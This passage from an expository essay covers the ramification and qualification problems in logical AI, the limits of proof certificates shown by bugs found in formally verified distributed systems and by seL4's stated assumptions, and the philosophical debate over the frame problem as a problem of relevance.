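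In a discussion with other researchers, Grünwald complained that it is unclear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent to be "caused" to have a value. This matters to someone who wants a theory of causation, but an engineer writing the rules for a suitcase probably knows well enough which fluents cause changes in which others.

McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, made a similar change without a new predicate. Earlier accounts had counted a change as a ramification if the action *implied* it, and they required the action to *cause* it. They wrote causal laws as one-way rules of inference, the device that Turner later used on the Yale shooting problem. Let S be the state before the action, E its direct effects, and S′ a candidate for the state afterwards. They accept S′ if

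S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢ L}

Here L is any single fact or its negation, S ∩ S′ contains the facts that are the same before and after, and ⊢ means that the causal rules let us derive what follows it from what precedes it. So every fact in the new state must be unchanged, be a direct effect, or follow from such facts by the rules.

In the suitcase example, the one rule is that having both latches up causes the case to be open. In the intended outcome, the left latch has stayed up, the right latch is up as a direct effect, and the case is open because of the rule, so all three facts are accounted for. In the unwanted outcome, the case has stayed closed, the right latch is up as a direct effect, and the left latch is down. A two-way constraint would let us derive the left latch's position from the other two facts, but the one-way rule does not. Nothing else accounts for the left latch being down,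 so the test rejects this outcome.

McCain and Turner proved that replacing constraints with the corresponding one-way rules can remove outcomes but never add any. Giving the dependencies a direction therefore gets rid of imaginary effects, such as the falling latch, but cannot reveal a real effect that the undirected constraints missed.

### Chains of causal rules

Thielscher's method follows a chain of effects one link at a time. It first applies the ordinary assumption that everything except the direct effects stays the same, and treats the result as provisional. If the provisional state breaks a constraint, the program applies causal rules until it reaches a state that satisfies them all. Each rule relates one change to another under some condition, for example:

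up(right) causes open if up(left)

At first, lifting the right latch gives a closed case with both latches up. The right latch has just changed and the left one is up, so the rule applies and the program changes "closed" to "open". If another rule turned on a light whenever the case was open, this change could trigger it.

The program also has to record which changes have already occurred. Thielscher describes two switches with a spring between them, so that closing either one opens the other. If somebody closes one switch while the other is closed, both are closed in the provisional state, whichever one the person moved. The program can determine which switch should open only if it has recorded which one the person just closed.

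Authors need not write all these rules by hand. They supply the constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which others, and a procedure generates the rules. For the suitcase, the list would state that each latch can influence the case, but that neither can influence the other latch. For the ten circuits with a shared main switch, the procedure produces 40 rules, and toggling the main switch requires a program to apply at most ten of them. (Sometimes no rule can repair a broken constraint, in which case Thielscher takes the action to be impossible.)

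### Compiling the constraints in advance

McIlraith's *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (1997) showed that for many theories a program can build the indirect effects into successor state axioms beforehand. Her example is a simplified water system for a power plant. One constraint is that if the power supply and pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank called the header. Suppose everything is working and somebody turns on the pump. A rule that minimizes change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks.

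McIlraith gets the correct one by assuming that when engineers write such a constraint, the fluent to the right of the arrow depends on those to the left. She also assumes that a fluent changes only through the effect axioms and the constraints that have it on the right. No constraint in the example has the state of the pump or the power supply on the right, so turning on the pump cannot break either of them.

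The method requires that the dependencies contain no cycles. It must be possible to arrange the fluents in layers, so that each depends only on fluents in lower layers. The suitcase meets this condition, with the latches in the lower layer and the case in the upper one. Each latch has an ordinary successor state axiom:

up(left, result(a, s)) ↔ a = lift(left) ∨ (up(left, s) ∧ a ≠ lower(left))

The right latch has the same axiom with "right" in place of "left". If no action in the theory shuts the case, it is open after action a if it was open before or if both latches are up after a:

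open(result(a, s)) ↔ open(s) ∨ (up(left, result(a, s)) ∧ up(right, result(a, s)))

The last step replaces the two statements about the latches after action a with the right-hand sides of their axioms. The resulting formula mentions only the action and the situation before it, so a program can use it like any other successor state axiom. The two switches with a spring between them fail the condition because each switch depends on the other.

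Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, later built a working system on a similar principle, so indirect effects need not be a computational obstacle in theories of this kind. McIlraith describes her first justification as an informal appeal to a completeness assumption, and then proves that her axioms agree with a precisely defined policy of smallest change with priorities. This proof shows that the axioms follow from the policy and the constraints, but whether the constraints mention every cause of a change depends on the power plant itself.

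### Bacteria on the pipe wall

The engineers' earlier axiom for bacteria listed only one way to colonise a clean pipe, which was to let in untreated river water. Suppose the new coating in fact uses up the disinfectant in the water, and that the few bacteria that survive treatment then grow on the wall. Write coated(w, s) if pipe w has the new coating, and disinfected(w, s) if its water carries enough disinfectant to keep bacteria off the wall. The two links in the chain are

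coated(w, s) → ¬disinfected(w, s)

¬disinfected(w, s) → colonised(w, s)

Growth takes time, and Thielscher suggests that one step should cover whatever happens until somebody has a chance to act again. Suppose the crew leaves the pipe alone for a month after lining it, so one step covers that month.

If the engineers write down both links and correct their bacteria axiom to match, every method above gives the right answer. In Thielscher's method, lining the pipe makes coated(w) true, which causes the disinfectant to run out, which causes bacteria to colonise the wall. McIlraith's procedure can compile the chain because it has no cycle. Even the nearest-world method succeeds, because only one state of a coated pipe satisfies both constraints. The pipe is then a simpler case than the suitcase, but the conclusions change if either link is missing.

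| Links in the world model | Disinfectant after a month | Bacteria after a month |
|---|---|---|
| neither | still there | none |
| the coating uses up disinfectant | gone | none |
| bacteria grow without disinfectant | still there | none |
| both | gone | on the wall |

In three of the four cases a program can prove that the pipe is free of bacteria, and the company's checker will accept the certificate. None of the methods can supply the missing knowledge. Thielscher writes in a footnote that nobody can expect to obtain an indirect effect if the formal description contains no knowledge that hints at it. *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem* (Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré, 2002) reports that researchers had by then accepted that ramifications require explicit causal laws. The laws can be few and general, but a person has to write them, or at least supply the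 constraints and influences from which a program generates them.

### Overlooked effects and underivable ones

People can miss an indirect effect in two ways. An *overlooked* effect follows from rules already in the model, but nobody has noticed it. Lin (2003) gives an example from the programming language C, in which a pointer is a variable that refers to a location in memory. In a large program, it is hard to see how changing the value of one pointer affects all the others. Yet the rule that pointers to the same location have the same value covers every case, and a machine can apply it thousands of times.

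The experts may have overlooked the bacteria, perhaps because a chemist contributed the link between the coating and the disinfectant, a microbiologist contributed the link between the disinfectant and the bacteria, and the two never spoke. If the specification forbids bacteria, a sound proof system will not produce a certificate for this recipe, because the world model implies that bacteria will grow. Requiring proofs helps here because the checker takes account of consequences that no single expert saw. If the specification doesn't mention bacteria, the engineers can still have a program list every fluent that changes after the lining, and read the list.

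An *underivable* effect does not follow from any rule in the model. Varzinczak (2010), in *On Action Theory Change*, describes an agent who believes that buying coffee from a machine leaves it in working order for the next customer. Then the person ahead buys a coffee and the machine stops working, perhaps because the powder has run out. The agent could not have derived this effect from the old theory, however long it reasoned. Varzinczak's methods show how to revise such a theory while changing as little of it as possible, but they apply only once somebody has learned that the theory is wrong. With drinking water, the company would rather learn this by testing a pipe than after customers have used the water.

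The company cannot tell from its model alone whether it has missed an effect that can't be derived from the model's rules. A program will prove that the disinfectant remains both when the coating is harmless to it and when the coating harms it but nobody has written the rule for that effect.

Whether an effect is derivable also depends on how basic the model's laws are. A model with the right laws of chemical reactions could imply that a coating uses up disinfectant, even if no one had written a rule about that coating. Lin compares this use of general constraints to "engineering from first principle". Ginsberg and Smith similarly suggest describing a collision between two blocks in terms of forces and accelerations when a rule about moving blocks gives no answer. Detailed world models could make it possible to derive many effects that a model with only coarse rules would miss. This is a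 serious argument for using them, especially if an AI system proposes recipes that no chemist has tried.

Even the most detailed chemical model would not predict the growth of bacteria unless somebody also included the bacteria and how they live. Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, observe that most work on physical reasoning assumes that the problem statement specifies all the relevant objects, substances and external events. They built a program that draws valid conclusions from very incomplete information about a toy world of containers. Such a program can allow for containers that nobody has mentioned. It is harder to see how it could allow for causal laws that nobody has mentioned, because almost any fluent might then change after any action, and the program could prove very little about the pipe.

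## The qualification problem: conditions nobody listed

The rule for opening a safe has three preconditions: the person has the key, the key fits, and the person is at the safe. If the lock has rusted or the key snaps, the safe stays shut even though all three hold. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to work as described.

### Seven ways for a telephone call to fail

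McCarthy and Hayes met this problem in the same telephone call that led them to the frame problem. Their repaired rule let them prove that p's call to q succeeds, but they then gave seven reasons why it might not:

1. Somebody has torn out the page with q's number.
2. p is blind.
3. Somebody has inked out the number.
4. The telephone company made a mistake in the entry.
5. q got a telephone only recently.
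6. The telephone system is out of order.
7. Something suddenly incapacitates q.

The original rule requires q to be listed in the book, so it already covers the fifth reason if that reason means q is not listed yet. One could add a condition to the rules for each of the other reasons. But McCarthy and Hayes remarked that we can think of as many more difficulties as we wish, and wrote of "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

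Unlike frame axioms, the conditions for making a telephone call can't be counted in advance, because each new condition may involve a fluent that was not already in the vocabulary, such as whether somebody has inked out a number in the phone book.

This is why they added *normally* and *probably* to their logic. From the rule that dialling the number of somebody at home normally leads to a conversation, a program could conclude that p and q will probably talk. It would not draw that conclusion if it also had the statement that the telephone system is "kaput" and a rule that nobody gets into conversation through a kaput system.

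### The rowboat

The problem got its name eight years later, in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977). The paper starts from a well-known puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a two-person boat. The puzzle does not explain how people use boats, so a program that solves it needs a general rule, roughly that if people get into a boat at one point on the shore, propel it to another point and get out, they are then at the second point.

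This rule can obviously fail if the rowboat leaks or has no oars. An author can add both conditions, but McCarthy imagines a critic who then demands another, that no passing hawk has dropped a cow turd on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy wanted to be able to write simply that people can cross in the boat unless something prevents it.

Even a complete list of conditions would not help much, because anyone using the rule would have to establish every condition on it. In *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher explains this with the standard example of a potato in the tail pipe of a car, which stops the engine from starting. If "there is no potato in the tail pipe" were an ordinary precondition, drivers could not conclude that their cars would start until they had checked the pipe. Even checking would not guarantee the condition, because somebody could put a potato in the pipe before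 the driver started the car.

Neither difficulty arises inside the puzzle, because its author decides whether the boat leaks, while people who own a real boat have to inspect it to find out.

### Is the frame problem a special case?

McCarthy suggested in the same paper that the frame problem may be a subcase of the qualification problem, and that a good solution to the qualification problem may also solve the frame problem. He added that nobody had fully carried out this reduction.

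The frame problem might reduce to the qualification problem because a frame axiom is also a rule with exceptions. The telephone stays where it is while p looks up a number, unless somebody steals it or the house burns down. A program that could reason with "this works unless something prevents it" could also reason with "this stays as it is unless something changes it". McCarthy's later law of inertia has this form, though it failed on the Yale shooting problem.

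Researchers have since found good solutions to the technical frame problem, but the qualification problem remains hard enough that Varzinczak, writing in 2010, declined to assume any solution to it. McCarthy could still be right, since people often solve a special case before the general one. But the difference in progress suggests that the special case is easier, probably because of where its exceptions come from. The exceptions to "facts persist" are the effects of actions, which an author has to write down anyway. Reiter's successor state axioms only rearrange that list. Nobody has a similar list of everything that might keep a boat from crossing a river.

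But the list of effects is complete only because Reiter's method assumes it is. In a real pipe, frost or rust under the lining may remove it, just as a crew with a stripping tool would, and nobody can name every such cause. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, observes that frame axioms are useful approximations but not strictly true in real settings. McCarthy's suggestion is therefore most convincing for the real world. In a theory that assumes causal completeness, the list of exceptions is complete by assumption, and the two problems look quite different.

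### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's eventual remedy was to gather all the unnamed obstacles into one predicate. For the boat, let ab(b, s) mean that something is wrong with boat b in situation s that would keep people from crossing in it. The rule for rowing a group of people g to the other bank, y, is then

at(g, x, s) ∧ at(b, x, s) ∧ ¬ab(b, s) → at(g, y, result(row(g, b, y), s))

If the people and the boat are at bank x and nothing is wrong with the boat, then after rowing to y the people are at y. Other rules state whatever obstacles the author happens to know:

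leaks(b, s) → ab(b, s)

¬has-oars(b, s) → ab(b, s)

The program then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the axioms allow, for example by circumscription. What it concludes depends on what people tell it:

| What the program learns | Is the boat abnormal? | Do the people get across? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the boat's condition | no, by assumption | yes |
| the boat leaks | yes | unknown |
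| the boat is chained to a post | no, by assumption | yes |
| the people rowed, but are still on the near bank | yes | no |

In the first case, although nobody has looked at the boat, the program also concludes that it has oars and does not leak, since otherwise it would be abnormal. In the second case, the program withdraws its prediction.

The abnormality predicate also helps when a crossing fails. If the rule had only the ordinary preconditions, the failure would contradict it, and the program could no longer reason sensibly about the boat. With the predicate, the program can accept the failure and infer that something was wrong, even if it cannot identify what.

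In the third case the prediction is wrong even though the program's input includes the chain. The program has no rule that a chained boat is abnormal, so it treats the chain as irrelevant. With the abnormality predicate, people don't have to check every obstacle before they act, but the program can account for an obstacle in advance only if someone knew about it and wrote a rule for it.

In 1987 Lifschitz found that simply minimising abnormality can also go wrong when one action makes another impossible. Thielscher illustrates this with a robot that can move blocks or glue them to a table. A glued block is abnormal because the robot cannot move it. Suppose the robot glues down block A and then tries to move it. We expect the gluing to work and the move to fail, which involves one abnormality, the immovable block. But two other scenarios also involve just one abnormality. In one, the glue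 was useless from the start, so the robot can move the block. In the other, the robot could not have moved or glued the block in the first place.

The program can draw only conclusions that hold in all these stories, so it can't conclude that any action will work. Thielscher describes the robot as paralysed. The glue goes bad for no reason, just as the gun becomes unloaded for no reason in the Yale shooting problem.

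Thielscher repairs this by assuming away unexplained *causes* of abnormality instead of abnormality itself. Gluing explains why the block no longer moves, but nothing explains why the glue would fail. The repaired theory gives the expected answers, and Thielscher reports that it works in a programming language for controlling robots. So the logical part of the qualification problem has a solution, at least for theories like these. Like the solutions to the ramification problem, it requires someone to have written down what causes what.

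Thielscher also separates two kinds of failure. A *strong* qualification makes an action impossible, as when the gripper jams. A *weak* qualification lets the robot carry out the action but prevents the usual effect, as when it drops the block on the way. The water company's crew might be unable to line a pipe that is full of water, while they might be able to coat a greasy pipe but the coating could then peel off.

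### Conclusions without a guarantee

A program that predicts a crossing in this way has proved that the people will get across *if* nothing is wrong with the boat, and has then assumed that nothing is. For somebody who is planning an afternoon on the river, that is a sensible way to think. A proof certificate is supposed to offer more. If the proof uses the assumption that nothing is abnormal, that assumption belongs in the world model, and the certificate then says that

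W, D and "nothing is abnormal" together imply S.

The company's checker can confirm that this implication holds, but not that nothing is abnormal.

Juba helps to show how much such premises can matter when there are many of them. Following Leslie Valiant, he calls a statement (1 − ε)-valid if it holds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases drawn from some fixed source. Ordinary deduction still works with such statements, but the error rates add up. If a conclusion follows from twenty premises that each hold in 99 per cent of cases, it holds in at least 80 per cent. With a hundred such premises, the error rates total 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. Juba also proves that this bound can't be improved without further knowledge of the cases.

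McCarthy and Hayes's rules for "probably" do not account for this. If each premise is probably true, the conclusion counts as probably true, however many premises there are. McCarthy and Hayes expected a program to reach contradictions occasionally, and thought that these should trigger a search for the mistake. They were wary of using numerical probabilities instead, partly because people ordinarily lack the information to assign them. That objection applies to a coating that an AI system has just invented, since there are no past cases from which to estimate how often the premises fail. The company would have to test pipes to get that information.

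### One yellow block

Some preconditions follow from facts that an author has already written down. Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, pointed out that the same constraint can act either as a source of indirect effects or as a source of preconditions. Their example is a world in which at most one block is yellow:

yellow(x, s) ∧ yellow(y, s) → x = y

Suppose at most one block can be yellow at a time, and somebody sets out to paint block B yellow while block A is yellow. On one reading of this constraint, painting B has an indirect effect, and A stops being yellow. On the other, the constraint adds a precondition, and nobody can paint B yellow until A is some other colour.

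The formula alone doesn't determine which reading is right. The second is more natural for paint, because painting one block does not change the colour of another. The constraint that a block is in at most one place has the same logical form, but when somebody moves a block, we expect it to leave its old place, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can move it. *Reasoning About Actions* proposes a language for specifying such constraints differently even when they look the same in logic. Causal rules can also determine which reading applies. If painting B would require A to change colour, and no rule makes painting B a cause of that change, then painting B is impossible.

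Thielscher objects that this is not the problem McCarthy had in mind. A precondition that follows from a constraint is an ordinary one, which a planner has to prove before acting, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that people take for granted. The objection is fair, because programs are good at deducing preconditions from known constraints.

The two readings do matter for harm specifications, however, because somebody can easily put a requirement in the wrong place. Suppose the engineers want the pipe walls to be free of bacteria. The formula is

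¬colonised(w, s)

for every pipe w and situation s. In the specification, this is something that the proof has to establish. Now suppose that somebody puts it in the world model instead, next to the laws of chemistry, perhaps because it looks like any other constraint. The world model then implies this part of the specification on its own. The proof is one line long and does not use the recipe, so a coating made of sugar would pass.

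If the world model also contains the true chain of causes, in which the coating uses up the disinfectant and bacteria then grow, the constraint and the chain cannot both hold for a pipe with the new coating. A program that treats the constraint as a precondition concludes that nobody can line a pipe with this coating, even though a crew can. No situation in the model then comes after such a lining, so any statement about all such situations is trivially true. The program can prove both that the water will contain no lead afterwards and that it will be full of lead.

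Engineers can test for this mistake. They can remove the recipe from the premises and see whether the proof still goes through, and they can ask for a proof that a crew is able to line at least one pipe. These tests are easy and worth doing, but engineers need judgement to interpret the results. Consider the axiom that water in lined pipes always carries enough disinfectant to keep bacteria off the wall. With this axiom, too, the proof that no bacteria grow would go through for any recipe, but the axiom could still be justified. It is justified if the company makes it true by dosing the water and measuring the disinfectant at every lined pipe, but not if nobody is responsible for the disinfectant.

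### Sixteen bugs in verified software

Something very similar has happened with software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers so that they can survive the failure of one, and they are notoriously hard to get right.

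The researchers spent more than eight months searching. They read the code, the specifications and the documentation, and formed hypotheses about what might be missing. They also built a tool that delayed, duplicated and reordered network messages and made the operating system return occasional errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

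| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| total | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system, and through it to the disk and the network. The proofs assume that this layer behaves in certain ways, and all eleven bugs there arose because it behaved differently. Nine of them could make a server crash or hang.

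One of Chapar's bugs closely resembles the axiom about disinfectant. Chapar uses algorithms designed for a reliable network, which delivers every message once, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. In the researchers' test, one user stores the word "NA" under some key and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores a reply. The network then delivers the "NA" update again, which overwrites "Request". A third user can now read the reply but finds no request, which the proof was supposed to rule out. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They had written the condition down, but the running system did not meet it.

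In Verdi, by contrast, one bug arose because the proof did not consider at all how much memory a function would use for nested calls. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server would run out of this memory while working out what the first had missed, and crash. The function that crashed was generated from verified code.

IronFleet's tools had a more alarming fault. The package included the wrong libraries for the prover, the program that searches for proofs, so the prover crashed. A second program was supposed to detect such crashes, but it stopped reading the output after the first message and reported success. The tools therefore accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. This matters for proof certificates too, because even when a checker is simple enough to trust, the scripts around it can misreport its result. Fonseca and colleagues recommend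 testing the tools on programs that should fail, which is easy to do.

The researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about whether a gap in its specification was a bug. When a message arrives twice, a server should carry out the request only once. IronFleet's servers did this, but the specification did not require it. The researchers disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew of the gap, but the property they had proved, as they understood it, never included this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make that clear. Someone who built a payment system on the original program might well have assumed that the proof covered repeated messages.

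The proofs were still useful. The researchers looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers co-ordinate, and found none in the verified systems. They also went through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the proofs did protect the protocols, which are the hardest part. A verified component can violate a property only if there is a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, whereas a single mistake is enough in the shim layer.

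Fonseca and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the unverified parts caused problems, mostly a few hundred lines at the boundary with the verified code. This is encouraging, because developers can test a few hundred lines thoroughly, and the researchers' own testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But the pattern may partly reflect where they looked, since they excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from the start. The sample is also small, with three prototypes and 16 bugs. The only earlier study of this kind they knew of, by Yang and colleagues, tested eleven compilers and found more than 325 bugs, eleven of them in a compiler with a machine-checked proof.

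The same question arises now that language models write much of the code. Antithesis' 2026 blog post *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* concerns programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. People have verified Raft's design, but most of these programs have no proof of their own. The post argues that such a program is only as reliable as its implementors' assumptions, whether the implementors are people or language models. Antithesis sells software testing and has an interest in making this argument, but it is consistent with what happened to Chapar. A language model that wrote both the program and its proof might well save months of work, but somebody would still have to check whether the proof's assumption about the network is true of the real network.

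### The list behind seL4

Besides the assumption about direct memory access, the published list behind the seL4 kernel's proofs includes:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state;
- the hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and people run it within its operating conditions;
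- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly;
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers know that the last of these is false. Someone may be able to learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover such timing channels. The developers explain that the proof remains valid but applies only to the channels in the model.

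The project calls the list exhaustive, and for the code itself this claim has solid support. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, somebody enumerated the kernel's entry points by hand, once. The prover then follows every call from those points, and the proof fails if any function it reaches has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. Here a machine does force people to complete the list, because the kernel calls a finite number of functions and the prover can find them all.

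It cannot do this for the physical world. The single line "The hardware works correctly" stands for an unlimited number of conditions, as ¬ab(b, s) does in the rule about the boat. The project acknowledges that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate these by other means. Even within the proof, there is one list of conditions that nothing forces to be complete. The developers had to work out which conditions keep the kernel's own use of memory safe while it runs, and they ask readers to trust that they found them all.

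For particular hardware, an engineer can replace a general condition with specific ones that a person can check, such as a permitted temperature range or a kind of memory that resists disturbance. To choose them, the engineer must already have some idea of which of the countless possible failures are worth considering for that machine in that place.

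## The frame problem as a problem of relevance

Since the late 1970s philosophers have used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how anyone decides which facts are worth considering. They were as interested in people as in programs. People usually notice what matters to a task and ignore the rest, and nobody could explain how.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett made the wider problem famous with a story that opens *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but never works out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along with the battery.

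R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers next build R2D1, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room without acting. The bomb explodes again while R2D1 is putting the thousands of irrelevant consequences it has found on a list of things to ignore.

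R1 failed to derive an indirect effect. A causal rule that things on a wagon move with the wagon would correct this, and the methods of Lin and Thielscher could apply it. Better rules would not help R1D1, because everything it deduces is already true and it could keep deducing true things forever. R2D1 tests for relevance, but it has to test one consequence at a time, so it is no faster. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why axioms about relevance cannot fix this. In classical logic, a new axiom never removes a conclusion, so the system would still derive all the useless theorems, along with statements that they are irrelevant.

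Dennett concluded that a robot has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it. People do this when they make a midnight snack. They rely on friction to keep the turkey between the slices of bread as they carry the sandwich to an armchair, and they don't consider whether the mayonnaise will dissolve the knife.

Dennett thought this problem was separate from the problem of induction, which is how experience can justify predictions. He asked readers to suppose that R1D1 already has the right probability for every effect. For example, it believes that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. R1D1 still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

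### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor thought the problem was more fundamental than the slowness of robots. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts thinking with reflexes. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. The reflex is *encapsulated*, meaning that your other beliefs cannot affect it. Fodor argued that perception is largely encapsulated too, since a visual illusion persists after people learn that it is one. But he thought that working out what to believe is not encapsulated at all. It resembles scientific discovery, in which the decisive evidence may come from a field that seemed unrelated to the question.

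His argument about the frame problem runs roughly as follows:

1. When somebody works out what an action will change, any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. Whether a belief does bear on the matter, and how much, depends on the whole body of belief.
3. A program applies rules to a few sentences at a time, and each rule responds only to features of those sentences.
4. So no such rule can pick out the beliefs that matter, unless the program first goes through everything it has stored.
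5. A program with as many beliefs as a person cannot go through them all each time it acts.

Fodor took this to be a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation.

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives examples that support the first two premises. The temperature outside the room would normally have nothing to do with rescuing a battery, but if it were −100 °C, the bomb would freeze and pulling out the wagon would be safe. If the battery were on the floor, it would no longer matter that the bomb was on the wagon.

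The step from the third premise to the fourth is less secure. An internet search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second. So a program can use anything it has stored without going through all of it. Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the frame problem, gives this example but thinks it doesn't solve the main puzzle, because somebody has to work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant before searching for them. The water company's engineers had the same difficulty, since they could have searched for "pipe coating" and "bacteria" in a few seconds but nobody thought to do so.

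Drew McDermott replied that people also fail to foresee consequences of their actions, even when they have all the information they need, so nobody should demand perfection from a program. A program could use shortcuts that usually work. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain which shortcuts to use, and that choosing them was the original problem. His answer is reasonable as a demand for a better theory of human thought, but it does little to show that a program cannot do what people do, because a shortcut can work well even if nobody can explain why.

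Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so turning the fridge off changes every particle in the universe. Shanahan points out that a logician can describe all of these changes in a short formula, so they pose no difficulty for the logic. The example shows that "most things stay the same" holds only for a suitable choice of vocabulary. Gryz adds that even ordinary properties can cause the same trouble. The location of an elementary particle changes all the time, and people leave it out of their plans because it makes no difference to them. On this view, choosing a vocabulary requires judging relevance. Engineers might choose the fifty fluents that make the pipe's chemistry easiest to predict, and those may not include the ones that matter to somebody who drinks the water.

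### Whether this is still the frame problem

Some AI researchers were unimpressed. Patrick Hayes, who had named the problem with McCarthy, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", as Gryz reports. McDermott gave his paper the subtitle "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He observed that most programs follow what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, and leaves every other stored fact alone without looking at it. It doesn't need to prove that the teapot is still the same colour. (If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of where the spoon is will now be wrong.)

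McCarthy took a milder view. In a note that SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, preserves as *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and finding another for the general one. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem", and agreed with him that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. This was premature, since McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem a year later.

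Hayes and McDermott had a good case about the name. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) also describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original difficulty, and Chow's *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (2013) observes that the reinterpretation has made it hard even to specify what the problem is. But Dennett admitted from the start that he was borrowing the term. He wanted it for the whole difficulty because he suspected that solutions to the narrow problem would move the trouble elsewhere. Reiter's method supports his suspicion to some extent, because it removes the frame axioms but still requires somebody to be sure that the list of causes is complete.

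Shanahan's article sorts the matter out by separating several questions that had gone under one name:

| Problem | Question | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| logical | How can we describe what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves unchanged? | more or less solved |
| computational | How can a program work out the effects of an action without going through the non-effects? | most symbolic programs use the sleeping-dog strategy |
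| epistemological | How can a program that stores its knowledge as sentences pick out what is relevant, when that depends on context? | disputed |
| metaphysical | What justifies the assumption that most things stay the same? | disputed |

The sleeping-dog strategy makes a robot fast, but Shanahan asks how the robot could ever determine that it had revised *all* the beliefs its action had made false, which it must do before it can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

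Philosophers still disagree about how serious the epistemological problem is. Fodor thought it threatened any computational theory of thought. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought that researchers had created it themselves by storing knowledge as separate facts. A program that uses context to pick out relevant facts must first recognise the context. To do that, it must know which features of the surroundings are relevant, which depends on a wider context, and so on without end. Dreyfus concluded that human skill does not work this way. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, is more hopeful about computation. He suggests that sentences of ordinary language combine the results of separate mental systems, that a creative "supposer" proposes new sentences, and that people then judge these by principles they already use to interpret what others tell them. He argues that a computational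 system could do all this in a reasonable time.

Gryz doubted that the logical solutions had settled much. In 2013 he asked why, if the problem was more or less solved, no one had built the thinking machines it had supposedly prevented. He guessed that researchers had lost faith in logic and moved on. That guess has held up well, since AI systems now do a great deal that none could do in 2013, mostly without a logical database of facts about the world.

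Much of this dispute does not affect a proof certificate. McCarthy's note returns to the Missouri program, which only checks steps that somebody else supplies. Such a checker, like the water company's, needs no way to determine what is worth deducing. But before anyone starts a proof, people have to choose the fluents and causal rules for the world model and the harms for the specification, and these choices depend on what they consider relevant.

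### What learned models add

Researchers tried several ways to build judgments of relevance into programs by hand. Minsky and, separately, Roger Schank proposed storing stereotyped situations, each specifying what a program should look for and what it could assume. Dennett thought that such programs worked well when events fit the stereotype, but that they recovered badly from surprises and could then be improved only by a designer. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, aimed to enter about 100 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. Up to thirty people at a time typed in facts such as that water flows downhill, and after six years they had entered over a million. Gryz remarks that such a database is useless without a mechanism for applying it.

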